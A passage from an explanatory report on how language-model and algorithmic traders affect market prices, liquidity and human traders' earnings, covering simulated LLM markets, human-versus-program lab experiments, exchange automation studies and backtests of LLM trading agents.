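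Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, gave traders different roles in a simulated stock market with an order book. Instructions of a sentence or two were enough to turn a language model into a value investor, who buys below the estimated value and sells above it, or a momentum trader, who follows trends. The traders kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Depending on the mix of roles, the market could produce bubbles or react too slowly to news. Lopez-Lira concludes that these traders follow their instructions rather than pursue profit, unlike the learning programs in the previous section, which drop whatever has lost money.

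Whether a market of language models forms a bubble depends on their owners' instructions, which would be private on a real exchange. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilizing instructions in commercial trading systems. But their experiment gave every trader in a market the same instruction, so it doesn't show what would happen if some firms ignored the rule and profited from a bubble.

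### When each trader holds one piece of the answer

Calculating a value from a few stated numbers is a small part of price discovery. In most markets nobody has all the facts, and traders have to infer what others know from their orders. In an early laboratory test of this, published in 1988, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder found that human traders pooled their information in some markets but not in others. Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth later analyzed 664 experimental markets and found that prices reflected nearly all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

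In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran laboratory markets with language models as the traders. Three traders bet on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits will exceed a million. A share pays 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. The answer depends on three facts, such as whether sales passed a target in each of three countries, and each fact is equally likely to be a yes or a no. The traders take turns trading with an automated market maker, which always quotes a price. A trader that cares only about the current turn does best by trading until the price equals its own estimate of the chance of a yes.

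At the easiest level, each of three traders is given one yes-or-no fact, and the share pays if at least two of the facts are yeses. If all three are, trader 1 moves the price to 0.75, since the share fails to pay only if both other facts are noes. Trader 2 can infer that trader 1's fact is a yes, because a no would have produced a price of 0.25. Trader 2's own fact is also a yes, so it moves the price to 1.

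At the hardest level, each trader knows the other two traders' facts but not their own, and the share pays only if exactly two are yeses. Suppose again that all three are yeses, so that the share is worth nothing:

1. Trader 1 sees two yeses. The share pays if trader 1's own fact is a no, so the price should be 0.5. That price tells everyone that facts 2 and 3 are not both noes, since the share would then be certain to pay nothing.
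2. Trader 2 also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5.
3. Trader 3 sees two yeses and asks what trader 2 would have done if fact 3 were a no. Trader 2 would have concluded from the first price that fact 2 was a yes, making exactly two, and would have moved the price to 1. Since the price stayed at 0.5, fact 3 must be a yes. All three are yeses, and trader 3 moves the price to 0.

This is a version of a logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that fully rational traders would reach the right price at all four of Galanis's levels, given enough rounds.

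In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 markets using eight models in teams of three, either three copies of one model or three different models. The median market gave the correct answer a probability of 0.91. The "April" column below comes from 576 further markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models available. The last two columns show how many markets ended within 0.1 of the correct price.

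| Level | When the share pays | Median probability on the right answer, January | Right price, best four January teams | Right price, April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two yeses | almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | three yeses (one fact is a no) | almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | three yeses (all are yeses) | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | exactly two yeses, own fact hidden | 0.5 | 22% | 17% |

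At the hardest level, the stronger models changed how markets failed but not how often. Among all the January teams, 30 percent of these markets ended with prices near certainty for the wrong answer and 38 percent ended near 0.5. With the April models, the figures were 10 and 66 percent. A price near 0.5 is less dangerous than a confident mistake, but it gives an observer no information about the answer.

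Galanis compares this with research on human reasoning, in which most people manage no more than two steps of the "she knows that he knows" kind. In a study he cites by Terri Kneeland, 93 percent of people were rational in the basic sense, but only 44 percent could carry the reasoning to a third level and 22 percent to a fourth. The comparison is indirect because Galanis did not test people in the same markets. Stronger models have come out since April, so the limit may have changed. When Galanis asked the January models separately about the hat puzzle, they described it fairly accurately. But nothing in the market identified the puzzle, and their comments while trading gave no sign that any had recognized it.

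The traders could have solved every level by telling each other the truth. In half of the settings Galanis let them post public comments, but this did not make prices more accurate. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40. They disclosed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds listed in their instructions, even when they had been told that the market would last nine rounds. A trader planning ahead would have disclosed most on its own last turn, when honesty could no longer reduce its profit, but traders 1 and 2 did not. Telling new traders what had happened in earlier markets did not make prices more accurate either, and it made the traders more secretive.

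Higher scores on general benchmarks mainly prevented very bad results and made little difference to the typical January market. Galanis estimates that a trader whose score rose by one point would earn about £10 more per market if the other two traders' scores stayed the same, but only about £3 more if theirs also rose by a point. Traders started with £1,000 and lost an average of £46, because the automated market maker gains when prices end up wrong.

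### Ignoring the crowd

Herding is trading with the crowd against one's own information. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested for it in 2009 with 32 financial professionals. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment with 32 simulated traders, averaging the answers of four language models. Hansen and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System but don't write on its behalf.

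The asset starts at 50, and news may change its value to 0 or 100. Traders act one after another. Each informed trader receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70 percent of the time. All traders see earlier trades, and a formula adjusts the price after each trade. Before learning the colour, a trader specifies what it would do for each colour.

If everyone knows there has been news, the price already reflects earlier trades correctly, so the best strategy is to buy on white and sell on blue. The professionals planned to do this 46 percent of the time and the language models 61 percent. Only the professionals ever followed the crowd.

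In the other version, news occurs only 15 percent of the time, and the market maker doesn't know whether it has occurred. The price therefore responds too little to earlier trades. An informed trader knows there has been news and that other traders are probably informed too, so the trader can profit by following them even against its own signal. The models planned to follow their own signals 97 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the professionals. Following the crowd would have been more profitable in 37 percent of the models' decisions, but they never followed it.

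In one example, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it planned to sell on blue. But it based these values only on the signal. Given the earlier trades as well, the asset was worth 96 on average after white and 83 after blue, so it should have bought in both cases.

The models avoided herding here by overlooking what other traders' decisions revealed, and Galanis's traders had trouble with the same inference at the harder levels. Overlooking this information costs the trader money but can help the market, because trading on a private signal puts new information into the price and copying the crowd does not. When Hansen and Lee gave the models extra guidance on maximizing profit, they herded in 47 percent of decisions. A trading firm would probably give such guidance,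 so the original result may not hold in commercial use.

Hansen and Lee also found that the models did not decide by calculation alone, because the colours of the signals affected their choices. With green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 99 percent of the time. With the colours reversed, they did so 51 percent of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they planned to trade the wrong way on both signals.

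Hansen and Lee suggest that AI trading could reduce bubbles caused by herding. Traders' behaviour could still be correlated, because they can make the shared errors that Ross and colleagues measured without copying one another.

### Leaving a fund before the others

In a run, traders care more about what others will do next than about what others know. In the withdrawal game in *Ex Machina*, the more investors withdraw before the fund's investments pay off, the more reason the rest have to leave. If the fund is healthy enough, everyone should stay, and if it is weak enough, everyone should leave. In between, each investor should stay if the others stay and leave if the others leave.

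In that middle range, Q-learning programs settled on a sharp rule for when to withdraw. When the investments could also fail outright, the programs withdrew too often, even from sound funds, because occasional losses gave them the same kind of learning bias that Dou and colleagues found in trading programs. The language models calculated the average return and were largely unaffected by the risk of failure.

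When the fund's health was in the middle range, language models with identical instructions formed different expectations about each other, so some stayed while others left. This is evidence against the assumption that copies of one model will always leave together, which is part of Danielsson's argument about faster crises. In this game, the models behaved more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's health instead of the exact figure, although varied information might be expected to keep them from acting together. Each then left when its estimate fell below a threshold close to the one that theory predicts.

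## Laboratory markets that mix people and machines

Only laboratory markets that mix people and programs let researchers measure how much people lose to machines with everything else held fixed. The experimenter decides how much money each person starts with and whether a program takes part. Markets made up entirely of language models include no people, and nobody can rerun a day on a real exchange without the programs to see what people would have earned. Researchers have run few of these mixed experiments, mostly with programs much simpler than today's AI traders.

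### Six people against six programs

IBM researchers Rajarshi Das, James Hanson, Jeffrey Kephart and Gerald Tesauro ran the first laboratory market experiments that mixed people and trading programs, and described them in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001). Each market had six people and six programs trading through an order book, with three buyers and three sellers in each group.

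The experimenter gives each buyer a private limit, the most that buyer may pay for a unit, and each seller a private minimum. Traders earn the difference between their limit or minimum and the price they trade at. If a buyer with a limit of 150 and a seller with a minimum of 50 trade at 100, each gains 50. The asset pays no dividends, so price discovery here means finding the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. Groups of people and groups of programs both find it reliably.

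The IBM team used two kinds of program. One, called ZIP, adds a profit margin to its limit, so a seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10 percent asks for $2.20. It then adjusts the margin in response to other traders' offers and trades. The other, called GD after its inventors Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut, uses recent trading to estimate the chance that somebody will accept each possible price, and picks the price with the highest expected profit. If a seller with a limit of $2.00 has a 90 percent chance of selling at $2.20 and a 40 percent chance at $2.60, the expected profit is 18 cents at the lower price and 24 cents at the higher one, so the program asks for $2.60. Das and colleagues made the programs pause between actions, for about one second in most markets and five in another, to give people a chance to trade with them.

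Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the UK government, reports that the programs in the six experiments earned on average 102.6 percent of what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price. The people earned 87.6 percent. A score can exceed 100 because a trade at any other price moves money from one side to the other. In the example above, a price of 90 gives the buyer 60 and the seller 40.

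The programs' extra earnings explain only part of the human shortfall. The two scores average about 95 percent for the whole market, so roughly 5 percent of the possible gains went to nobody. Earlier markets of only people or only programs had come close to 100 percent. Prices also stayed far from equilibrium. Mixing people with programs therefore made this market work worse and left the people with less.

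There were only six experiments, and four used the same version of GD. But De Luca and Cliff repeated the test a decade later and again found that the programs outperformed people. In *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, they reported that a newer program did even better against people.

### When people keep up

In the IBM design, every trader receives a full set of buying or selling instructions at the same moment, which favors whoever reacts first. When the Foresight reviewers ran new experiments in which instructions arrived gradually, the programs' lead was no longer clear.

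Other experiments, surveyed by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues in *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, also suggest that the human disadvantage depends on the design. In Gjerstad's 2007 experiment, markets captured more than 99.5 percent of the possible gains, yet people still earned less than the programs. Most of the gap came from human sellers, since human buyers did about as well as automated ones. Programs that waited longer between orders earned more than quick ones, because a program that keeps raising its bids pushes up the price it has to pay. In a 2020 experiment by Peng and co-authors, fast ZIP programs beat people in only one of the market structures tested, and people earned more in the others.

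Feldman and Friedman's experiments came closest to a market dominated by machines, with one person among 29 programs or five among 25. People usually earned less than the programs, but they sometimes did better in crashes, when they sold faster after a loss. They did not affect price stability in these large markets, but they tended to make prices less stable in markets of five people and five programs.

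Bao and colleagues conclude that programs earn more than people on average, especially early in a session, but that people may adapt faster to extreme price swings and complicated markets. This human advantage is over simple programs with narrow rules, and it may not hold against an AI trader that can also adapt.

### More accurate prices at the traders' expense

Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, measured both how a program affects prices and how much it costs people. In 40 sessions of eight or nine people, 344 students traded two shares, A and B, over ten periods. Share A paid a random dividend averaging 24 units a period, and B always paid exactly 24 more than A. With ten dividends left, A was worth 240 on average and B 480, and B should have cost 240 more than A, whatever traders thought A was worth.

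An arbitrage program makes a riskless profit when the prices of A and B differ by more than their dividends do. If someone bids 500 for B while someone else offers A at 230, the program sells B and buys A for a net 270. It then owes the buyer of B 240 more in dividends than it receives from A, which leaves a profit of 30.

Angerer and colleagues tested three versions of the program, one per market. The fast version took any such opportunity at once. The slow version waited until people had taken four more actions, then traded only if the opportunity was still there. The third version supplied liquidity. When a person bid for one share, it bid the same price, less a margin for itself, for the other. As soon as someone accepted, it sold the first share to the original bidder.

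| Program in the market | Average error in B's price relative to A's | Average distance of A / B from true value | Program's profit per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 38% / 38% | |
| Slow | 18% | 31% / 25% | 329 |
| Fast | 18% | 39% / 29% | 993 |
| Liquidity-supplying | 10% | 34% / 22% | 1,220 |

All three programs brought the prices of A and B into line with each other, but only the liquidity-supplying program reliably brought them closer to what the shares were worth, mainly for B. On average, B's price was also closer to its value with the slow and fast programs. However, a test that ranks the sessions found no difference, so a few badly mispriced sessions without a program probably explain the gap. None of the programs used an estimate of what the shares were worth. The liquidity-supplying program helped because its bids added buying pressure when prices were too low, and its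 offers added selling pressure when they were too high.

The dividends and starting cash fixed the total that everyone could earn, so all of the program's profit came from people. They earned less even though prices became more accurate. The fast program earned three times as much as the slow one without making prices any more accurate, so its extra speed only moved more money from people to the program.

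The losses were modest, and even the most profitable program took only about 3 percent of the 4,180 in cash and shares that each person started with. Earnings varied much more from person to person, with a standard deviation of 57 percent. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test earned more, and those who bought and sold repeatedly within a period earned less. Angerer and colleagues found no sign that the programs took more from low scorers or frequent traders, but their estimates are imprecise enough that they could have missed a moderate difference.

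Each market had only one program. Angerer and colleagues expect that competition between liquidity-supplying programs would improve prices further and reduce what people pay, but Dou and colleagues found that competition between learning programs can weaken.

### Expecting a program

Trading programs may change a market without trading in it, if people behave differently when they think a program is present. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, tested this with 216 people in Germany, all men and mostly students, in markets of six. Each share paid an average dividend of 24 units in each of 15 rounds, so its expected value started at 360 and fell by 24 a round. Bubbles are common in this design.

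Before trading began, Farjam and Kirchkamp showed everyone a word cloud of what earlier participants had expected a trading program to do. They then told one group that all its traders were people, and another that a program might be taking part, though both groups consisted only of people. A third group received the same message as the second and did include a program, which made the message truthful.

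Bubbles were clearly smaller in the markets where people thought a program might be present. Prices also seemed to move less from one trade to the next, and trades to follow each other more quickly, but the evidence for both was weaker. No program traded in either of the first two groups, so no money went to one, and the expectation could only change how the six people divided their earnings.

Farjam and Kirchkamp could not say why the expectation of computer traders mattered. People may get less excited when they play against a computer, or they may expect it to trade sensibly and so see less chance of reselling an overpriced share. An experiment by Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa fits the second explanation. They put one person in a market with five programs that always traded at the true value, told the person so, and found that no bubbles formed.

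Other evidence on announcements is mixed. Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt ran six sessions in each of three conditions and found that markets with a trading program were more efficient than all-human markets when people knew about the program, but less efficient when they did not. Angerer and colleagues told participants in half of their all-human sessions that a program might take part and found no significant effect. The average distance between price and value was 32 percent with the announcement and 43 percent without it, a difference in the same direction as Farjam and Kirchkamp's result. With only eight sessions on each side, the test could easily have missed a real effect. It is too early to act on Farjam and Kirchkamp's suggestion that reminding human traders about the machines would reduce bubbles.

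### What short sessions with students leave out

Angerer and colleagues' sessions lasted about two and a half hours and paid an average of £22, while Farjam and Kirchkamp's paid about €11. Participants in the British experiment whose market account ended below zero earned nothing from trading, so large gambles were less risky than they would be with savings. It is also unclear what people would learn over months. Between the first and third markets, the liquidity-supplying program's share of trades fell from 37 to 29 percent, while the fast program's rose from 21 to 27 percent and the slow program's from 8 to 15 percent.

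People could not leave the laboratory market. A student losing to a program stays until the session ends, whereas an investor can switch to an index fund or stop trading. In the Glosten and Milgrom model, trading can stop when uninformed customers leave. These experiments therefore measure how much people lose if they stay, but not how many would stay. Measuring losses of real money requires trading records from real accounts.

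These experiments also leave out how accurate prices benefit companies and people who never trade, because participants use the price only for trading. The students bear the cost of a more accurate price and get nothing in return.

None of these programs was a language model. Henning and colleagues compared language models with people who had traded in separate markets, as did *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025). Such comparisons show whether models and people behave alike, but not how much people would lose by trading against the models.

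### Trading through a machine

A person may also take part in a market by having a program trade for them. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, gave participants a set of trading robots that they could start, stop and replace while still trading by hand. According to the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, bubbles were as large and as frequent as in sessions with only manual trading. In the early periods, spreads were wider, and there were sudden crashes and price surges that did not occur under manual trading. The programs that Angerer and colleagues wrote had improved prices, so a program's effect may depend on who chooses it and what it does.

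Those robots still left their owners in charge, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on its Claude models bargained over the belongings of 69 employees with no human involvement until the deals were done. Anthropic had first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and given each a $100 budget. It ran the market four times with the same people and goods. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods from only one run, an all-Opus market with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

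In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across all four runs, having Opus rather than Haiku raised a seller's price by $2.68 and cut a buyer's by $2.45, on a median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, although Anthropic notes that an earlier study by Imas, Lee and Misra found people's instructions mattered.

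People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. In a survey before Anthropic revealed which model had represented whom, participants ranked their results from all four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference small enough to be chance. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06.

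These answers are weaker evidence than the prices. Even if 70 percent of people could tell which result was better, a split of 17 to 11 among 28 would be unsurprising. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so an average near 4 could come from unfair deals in both directions that cancel out. People may also care more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

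Haggling over a second-hand bike also differs from trading shares. An order book shows every agent the same best price, so a weaker agent would lose less through bargaining and more through its choices of what to buy, when to buy it and how to split up a large order. Those losses would be harder to see. Customers who trade through agents of their own choosing, as Robinhood now allows, see only what their own agent earned. Anthropic's employees could compare four results and still often preferred the worse deals.

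## What happened to prices and liquidity when trading was automated

Economists measure what automation did to real exchanges by studying events that brought more algorithms into some shares than into others. Most of this evidence covers 2001 to 2018, so it concerns algorithmic trading before language models. It is fairly clear that trading became cheaper and that prices absorbed public news quickly. Economists still disagree about whether prices came to reflect less information before it became public.

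### Automatic quotes in New York

Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange typed in each new bid and ask by hand, and they could barely keep up. The exchange then let software publish a new quote whenever the order book changed. It started with six large companies on January 29, added more than 200 over the next two months and switched the rest over on May 27. Trading programs, which depend on up-to-date quotes, became much more active. In the most heavily traded fifth of stocks, electronic messages rose by about 50 percent.

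Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) used this timetable to study 1,082 stocks in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* On any given day they could compare stocks that had already switched with stocks that had not, which removes the effect of anything that moved the whole market, such as that year's rise in share prices. The exchange started with large, active companies whose market makers liked new technology, so the order was not random. Apart from size and trading activity, though, the early stocks did not differ measurably from the others.

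Among the largest fifth of companies, the gap between the quoted price and the midpoint of the bid and ask fell by half a basis point, from an average of about 5.3. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so the saving was about 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. The cost traders actually paid fell less, by about 0.17 basis points. Fewer shares were on offer at the best price, but Hendershott and colleagues calculate that even large orders became cheaper on balance. They found no significant effect for smaller companies, possibly because most switched on the last day, which left few stocks to compare them with.

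The saving came from a sharp fall in the part of the spread that market makers lose to adverse selection. Suppose the midpoint is $100.00 and a customer buys at $100.05. If the midpoint has risen to $100.03 five minutes later, the market maker has lost three of the five cents to adverse selection and kept two. After the switch, the part that market makers kept went up. Hendershott and colleagues had expected it to fall, because they thought that algorithms would compete and drive market makers' revenue down. They suggest that the first good programs had few rivals because new ones take time to build.

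Automated trading can lower adverse selection in two ways. A program can cancel an old offer as soon as public news arrives, which avoids a loss to someone who was merely faster. It can also detect an investor trading on private research and move its price away, which reduces the investor's profit from that research. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, that profit is the reason anyone does the research. Spreads narrow in both cases, so data on spreads cannot distinguish them.

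Evidence from other exchanges mostly also links automated trading to better liquidity. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan cite a study in which high-frequency traders cut back after an exchange changed its fees for electronic messages, and spreads and other investors' trading costs rose. In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced frequent auctions with continuous trading, in which speed matters more. Aldridge reports that liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies, while efficiency changed little for the largest. In New York, only the larger companies had clearly benefited.

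### A few seconds ahead

*High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) used trading records that identified the fast traders, which researchers rarely get. Nasdaq had marked the trades of 26 high-frequency firms in 120 stocks throughout 2008 and 2009. These firms accounted for about 42 percent of trading in the large stocks and 18 percent in the small ones. The data did not include the fast trading desks of big banks.

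Brogaard and colleagues used a statistical model to split each stock's price into lasting and temporary parts. If a fund's selling pushes a share from $50.00 to $49.90 and the price soon returns, the dip was temporary. If bad news moves the share to $49.90 and it stays there, the change is lasting. On the whole, high-frequency firms traded in the direction of lasting changes and against temporary ones, so they pushed prices toward lasting values. In large stocks, every $10,000 of unexpected net buying through high-frequency firms' market orders was associated with a lasting rise of 0.55 basis points, compared with 0.34 for other traders' market orders. The pattern was stronger on the most volatile days.

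By contrast, other traders tended to accept the firms' limit orders just before the price moved against the firms, although spreads and exchange rebates more than covered the losses. At the time of 209 announcements of economic data, such as consumer confidence, the firms' market orders traded in the direction of the news and their limit orders traded against it. The limit orders were larger in total, so the firms supplied liquidity on balance when other market makers might have withdrawn.

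The firms' market orders predicted prices only three or four seconds ahead. Most of that information would presumably have reached prices soon anyway. Brogaard and colleagues note that the social value of the trading depends on whether fast firms interpret news better or just react to it first. They also say they cannot tell from their data how other investors would have behaved without the fast firms.

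Share prices seem to adjust quickly to company news. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024) studied earnings announcements, most of which come out after the main trading session. A company's share price almost always jumped when it reported, and other companies' prices often jumped too. After 2016, the returns from trading on the news after its release were consistent with efficient pricing. The study does not establish that algorithms were responsible.

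### The month before an earnings report

Weller looked instead at the weeks before the news. *Tick Size Tolls* (Lee and Watts, 2018) defines his measure, the jump ratio, as the return from the day before an earnings report to two days after it, divided by the return from 21 days before the report to two days after it.

Take two companies whose shares both cost $100 a month before they report and $110 two days afterwards:

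| | Price a month before | Price just before the report | Price two days after | Jump ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $100 | $106 | $110 | 4 / 10 = 0.4 |
| Company B | $100 | $102 | $110 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |

Investors in company A had worked out most of the good news and traded on it before the company published its report, while investors in company B had not. Both prices reached $110 immediately after the report, so they would score the same on a test of how quickly markets absorb public news. But anyone who relied on company B's price in the preceding weeks, including a shareholder who sold, had a worse estimate of the company's value.

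Weller found that prices held less information ahead of disclosures when algorithms were more active. To argue that the algorithms were the cause, he used differences in share prices. The minimum price step is one cent, which is a larger fraction of a $5 share's price than of a $100 share's, and algorithms trade more where that fraction is smaller. However, companies with high share prices may differ from others in ways that also affect how much investors know about them, which would weaken his argument.

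Lee and Watts had a better source of variation, an SEC experiment. Starting in October 2016, the SEC raised the minimum price step from one cent to five for 1,200 randomly chosen smaller companies and left it at one cent for about 1,400 others. A wider step makes it more expensive for a program to get ahead of other people's orders by offering a slightly better price, and leaves fewer outdated quotes for it to exploit. Four common measures of algorithmic trading fell by about 11 percent on average.

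In the month before earnings reports, prices in the five-cent group became better predictors of the earnings surprise, and jump ratios fell. Visits to these companies' filings on the SEC's website rose, which suggests that investors were doing more research, not only trading differently. Prices also did not take longer to settle after the announcement. But spreads widened by about 24 basis points, and trading volume fell by about 18 percent. The rule change therefore made trading more expensive and prices more informative, as in the 90-or-110 example, where more informed traders meant a wider spread and faster price discovery.

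Because the SEC assigned companies at random, the wider step almost certainly caused these changes. It is less certain that it did so through its effect on algorithms. A five-cent step also raises the profit on every limit order, including those of patient investors who have done research, which could by itself encourage research. The experiment covered only companies worth up to $3 billion.

### Did research weaken, or did researchers hide?

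The main contrary evidence comes from Canada. In *Trading on Long-Term Information*, Garriott and Riordan (2020) used 11 years of Toronto trading records, which identify each trader by an anonymous code. They picked out accounts that repeatedly built large positions in the right direction before earnings surprises, and accounts whose trades predicted the price five seconds later.

The first group's profits on large surprises grew steadily to about C$3 billion between 2005 and 2015, whereas they should have fallen if fast programs were taking the rewards of research. The fast group's profits shrank. The jump ratio showed no trend over the period and no link with the amount of short-term trading, even when Garriott and Riordan used Weller's share-price method.

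The successful investors seem to have protected themselves by being patient. They spread their purchases over many weeks and used limit orders for more than half of their trading, so they often bought from sellers who were in a hurry. Prices tended to move slightly against the direction of their trades. The fast traders sold to them before good news and bought from them before bad news.

Garriott and Riordan therefore offer another explanation for Weller's result. Informed investors may do as much research as before but hide their trades better, partly because short-term traders give them more opportunities to buy and sell unnoticed. Prices could then contain less information before earnings announcements even if investors know just as much.

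The study selects the accounts with the best records over the whole period, so it would mostly miss investors who gave up research along the way. Its jump ratio, as printed, also leaves the announcement itself out of the denominator. Such a ratio swings wildly when the earlier return is close to zero, which could hide a real relationship. Garriott and Riordan acknowledge that the ratio may be a poor measure of efficiency.

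Prices are less useful to people who rely on them, such as companies that look to their share price for guidance, whether investors have stopped doing research or have learned to hide what they know. The difference matters for policy, because slowing down algorithms would help if they discourage research but might achieve little if informed investors are good at hiding what they know.

### Over decades

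Looking a month ahead is a narrow test, since managers and lenders care about how a company will do over several years. In *Have financial markets become more informative?*, Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016) found that share prices had become better at predicting companies' earnings three to five years ahead since 1960. A 2012 draft by Bai and colleagues, which used both stock and bond prices, had found no improvement over the same period. The answer seems to depend on the measure and the horizon.

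Maryam Farboodi and co-authors found that the improvement came mainly from the shares of large, fast-growing companies, while the rest of the market saw little of it. This fits the idea that investors direct new computing power at the companies where they can make the most money. It also means that an average across the market, or a study of the S&P 500 alone, can hide a widening gap between these companies and the rest.

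Long-horizon information matters most for investment. socialscience.international's *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* argues that a price that predicts the near future is of little use to managers, because the near future will soon be known anyway. It also argues that forecasting a company's long-term prospects takes human judgement about its strategy. This last claim may stop being true as language models improve.

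None of these trends isolates the effect of automation, because accounting rules, the mix of listed companies and the amount of money in index funds have also changed since 1960. The long-run studies do show that prices did not become generally less informative as trading was automated, at least for large companies. That is compatible with Weller's finding, which comes from comparing stocks with more and less algorithmic trading, not from tracking the market over time.

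### Generative AI in people's hands

Most evidence on generative AI in real markets concerns people who use it to help them decide, not programs that trade by themselves. When ChatGPT goes down, many investors lose the tool at once for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that during these outages trading volume fell, especially in companies that had just published news, and spreads narrowed.

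In the Glosten and Milgrom model, the spread shrinks when fewer customers know more than the market maker. The narrower spreads during ChatGPT outages therefore suggest that investors who use ChatGPT trade, on average, as informed traders and not as noise traders. Outages last only hours, so they provide little evidence of what would happen to prices if the tool disappeared for good.

Professional investors may be gaining too. Galanis cites a 2026 study by Sheng and co-authors, which found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 percent a year more than non-adopters, after adjusting for risk. Funds choose whether to adopt, so part of the gap may reflect better managers or larger budgets. The gap also doesn't show how funds used the AI, since a fund would count as an adopter whether its analysts used AI to read filings faster or it let a model pick shares.

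Gains of this kind should shrink as more investors use the same tools. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang used ChatGPT to classify news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. Trading on its answers would have been profitable, but the returns declined as language models spread. The decline is consistent with other traders acting on the same readings, and with Shimao's prediction that better analysis is worth less once competitors have it. The market benefits when this happens, because prices react more fully to news on the first day.

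### Do language-model traders make money?

There is little sign so far that language models trading by themselves beat the market. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran 91 backtests, or simulations of trading at past prices, with six models from four companies. Beta is the return an investor earns from exposure to the market. A portfolio that moves 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market gains 12 percent when the market gains 10 percent, without any skill. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what such exposures earn.

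None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to common investing styles accounted for a median of 78 percent of the return. The agents' choices did no better than stocks picked at random from the same sector on the same day. The agents bought the companies with the most positive news, yet they earned as much when Wang removed the headlines.

Wang's agents followed instructions well. A single rule about holding cash reduced the share of money that one agent kept in stocks by about 30 percentage points, and the reduction appeared in all six pairs of runs that tested it. Similarly, in the laboratory markets, a sentence in the instructions could turn a language model into a value investor or a trend-follower. A fund that already has a profitable rule could therefore use such an agent to carry it out, but the profit would come from the rule.

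Chance alone can make a model look skilful. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If results follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. Detecting a true 2-point difference between two models would take more than 40 runs of each, and those runs would still cover only one stretch of market history. Public contests between trading models usually run each model once.

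Backtests can also give a model information from the future. A model trained on text from 2024 may remember which shares did well in 2023, so a test on 2023 prices measures its memory. Restricting the test to the period after training leaves only a few months of data. Many backtests also match news to prices by date. If a company publishes good results at 6 p.m., such a test can let the agent buy at that day's closing price, two hours before the results came out. Wang's system replays each news item at the time it was published.

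*The Alpha Illusion*, published by Ye and co-authors in May 2026, reviews LLM trading agents. According to harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, they found that reported performance can collapse when agents are tested on data from after the model's training period. They also criticize short samples and the neglect of trading costs, which can be decisive for an active trader. Spreads and price impact that take 0.05 percent of a portfolio every trading day add up to more than 12 percent a year.

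Testing many strategies also produces false positives, a problem older than AI. If a researcher tests 100 worthless strategies, about five will pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck, and a language model can produce thousands of candidates in a day. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating a statistical link between a signal and later returns as actual profit.

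Trading with real money avoids the leaks. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users deposited their own cryptocurrency and wrote instructions for copies of one model, Qwen3-235B, which traded 12 memecoins (tokens that began as internet jokes). The model ran about 7.5 million times, or roughly 100 times a day for each account. This is one of the few records of thousands of AI traders using the same model in a real market. But memecoins pay their holders nothing, so traders have no earnings to predict, and three weeks is too short to separate skill from luck. The same laboratory later ran a system on a larger exchange, mostly with pretend money.

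These results cover only agents that researchers and small firms have described in public. Trading firms have used other kinds of learned models for years and have good reason to keep profitable ones secret, so the published record probably understates what the best private systems earn. The record is also biased toward profitable agents, because people who build unprofitable ones seldom write about them. The results support only the narrow conclusion that a general-purpose language model that picks shares by reading the news has not been shown to earn more than its market exposure would give it.

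## What index funds show about trading without analysis

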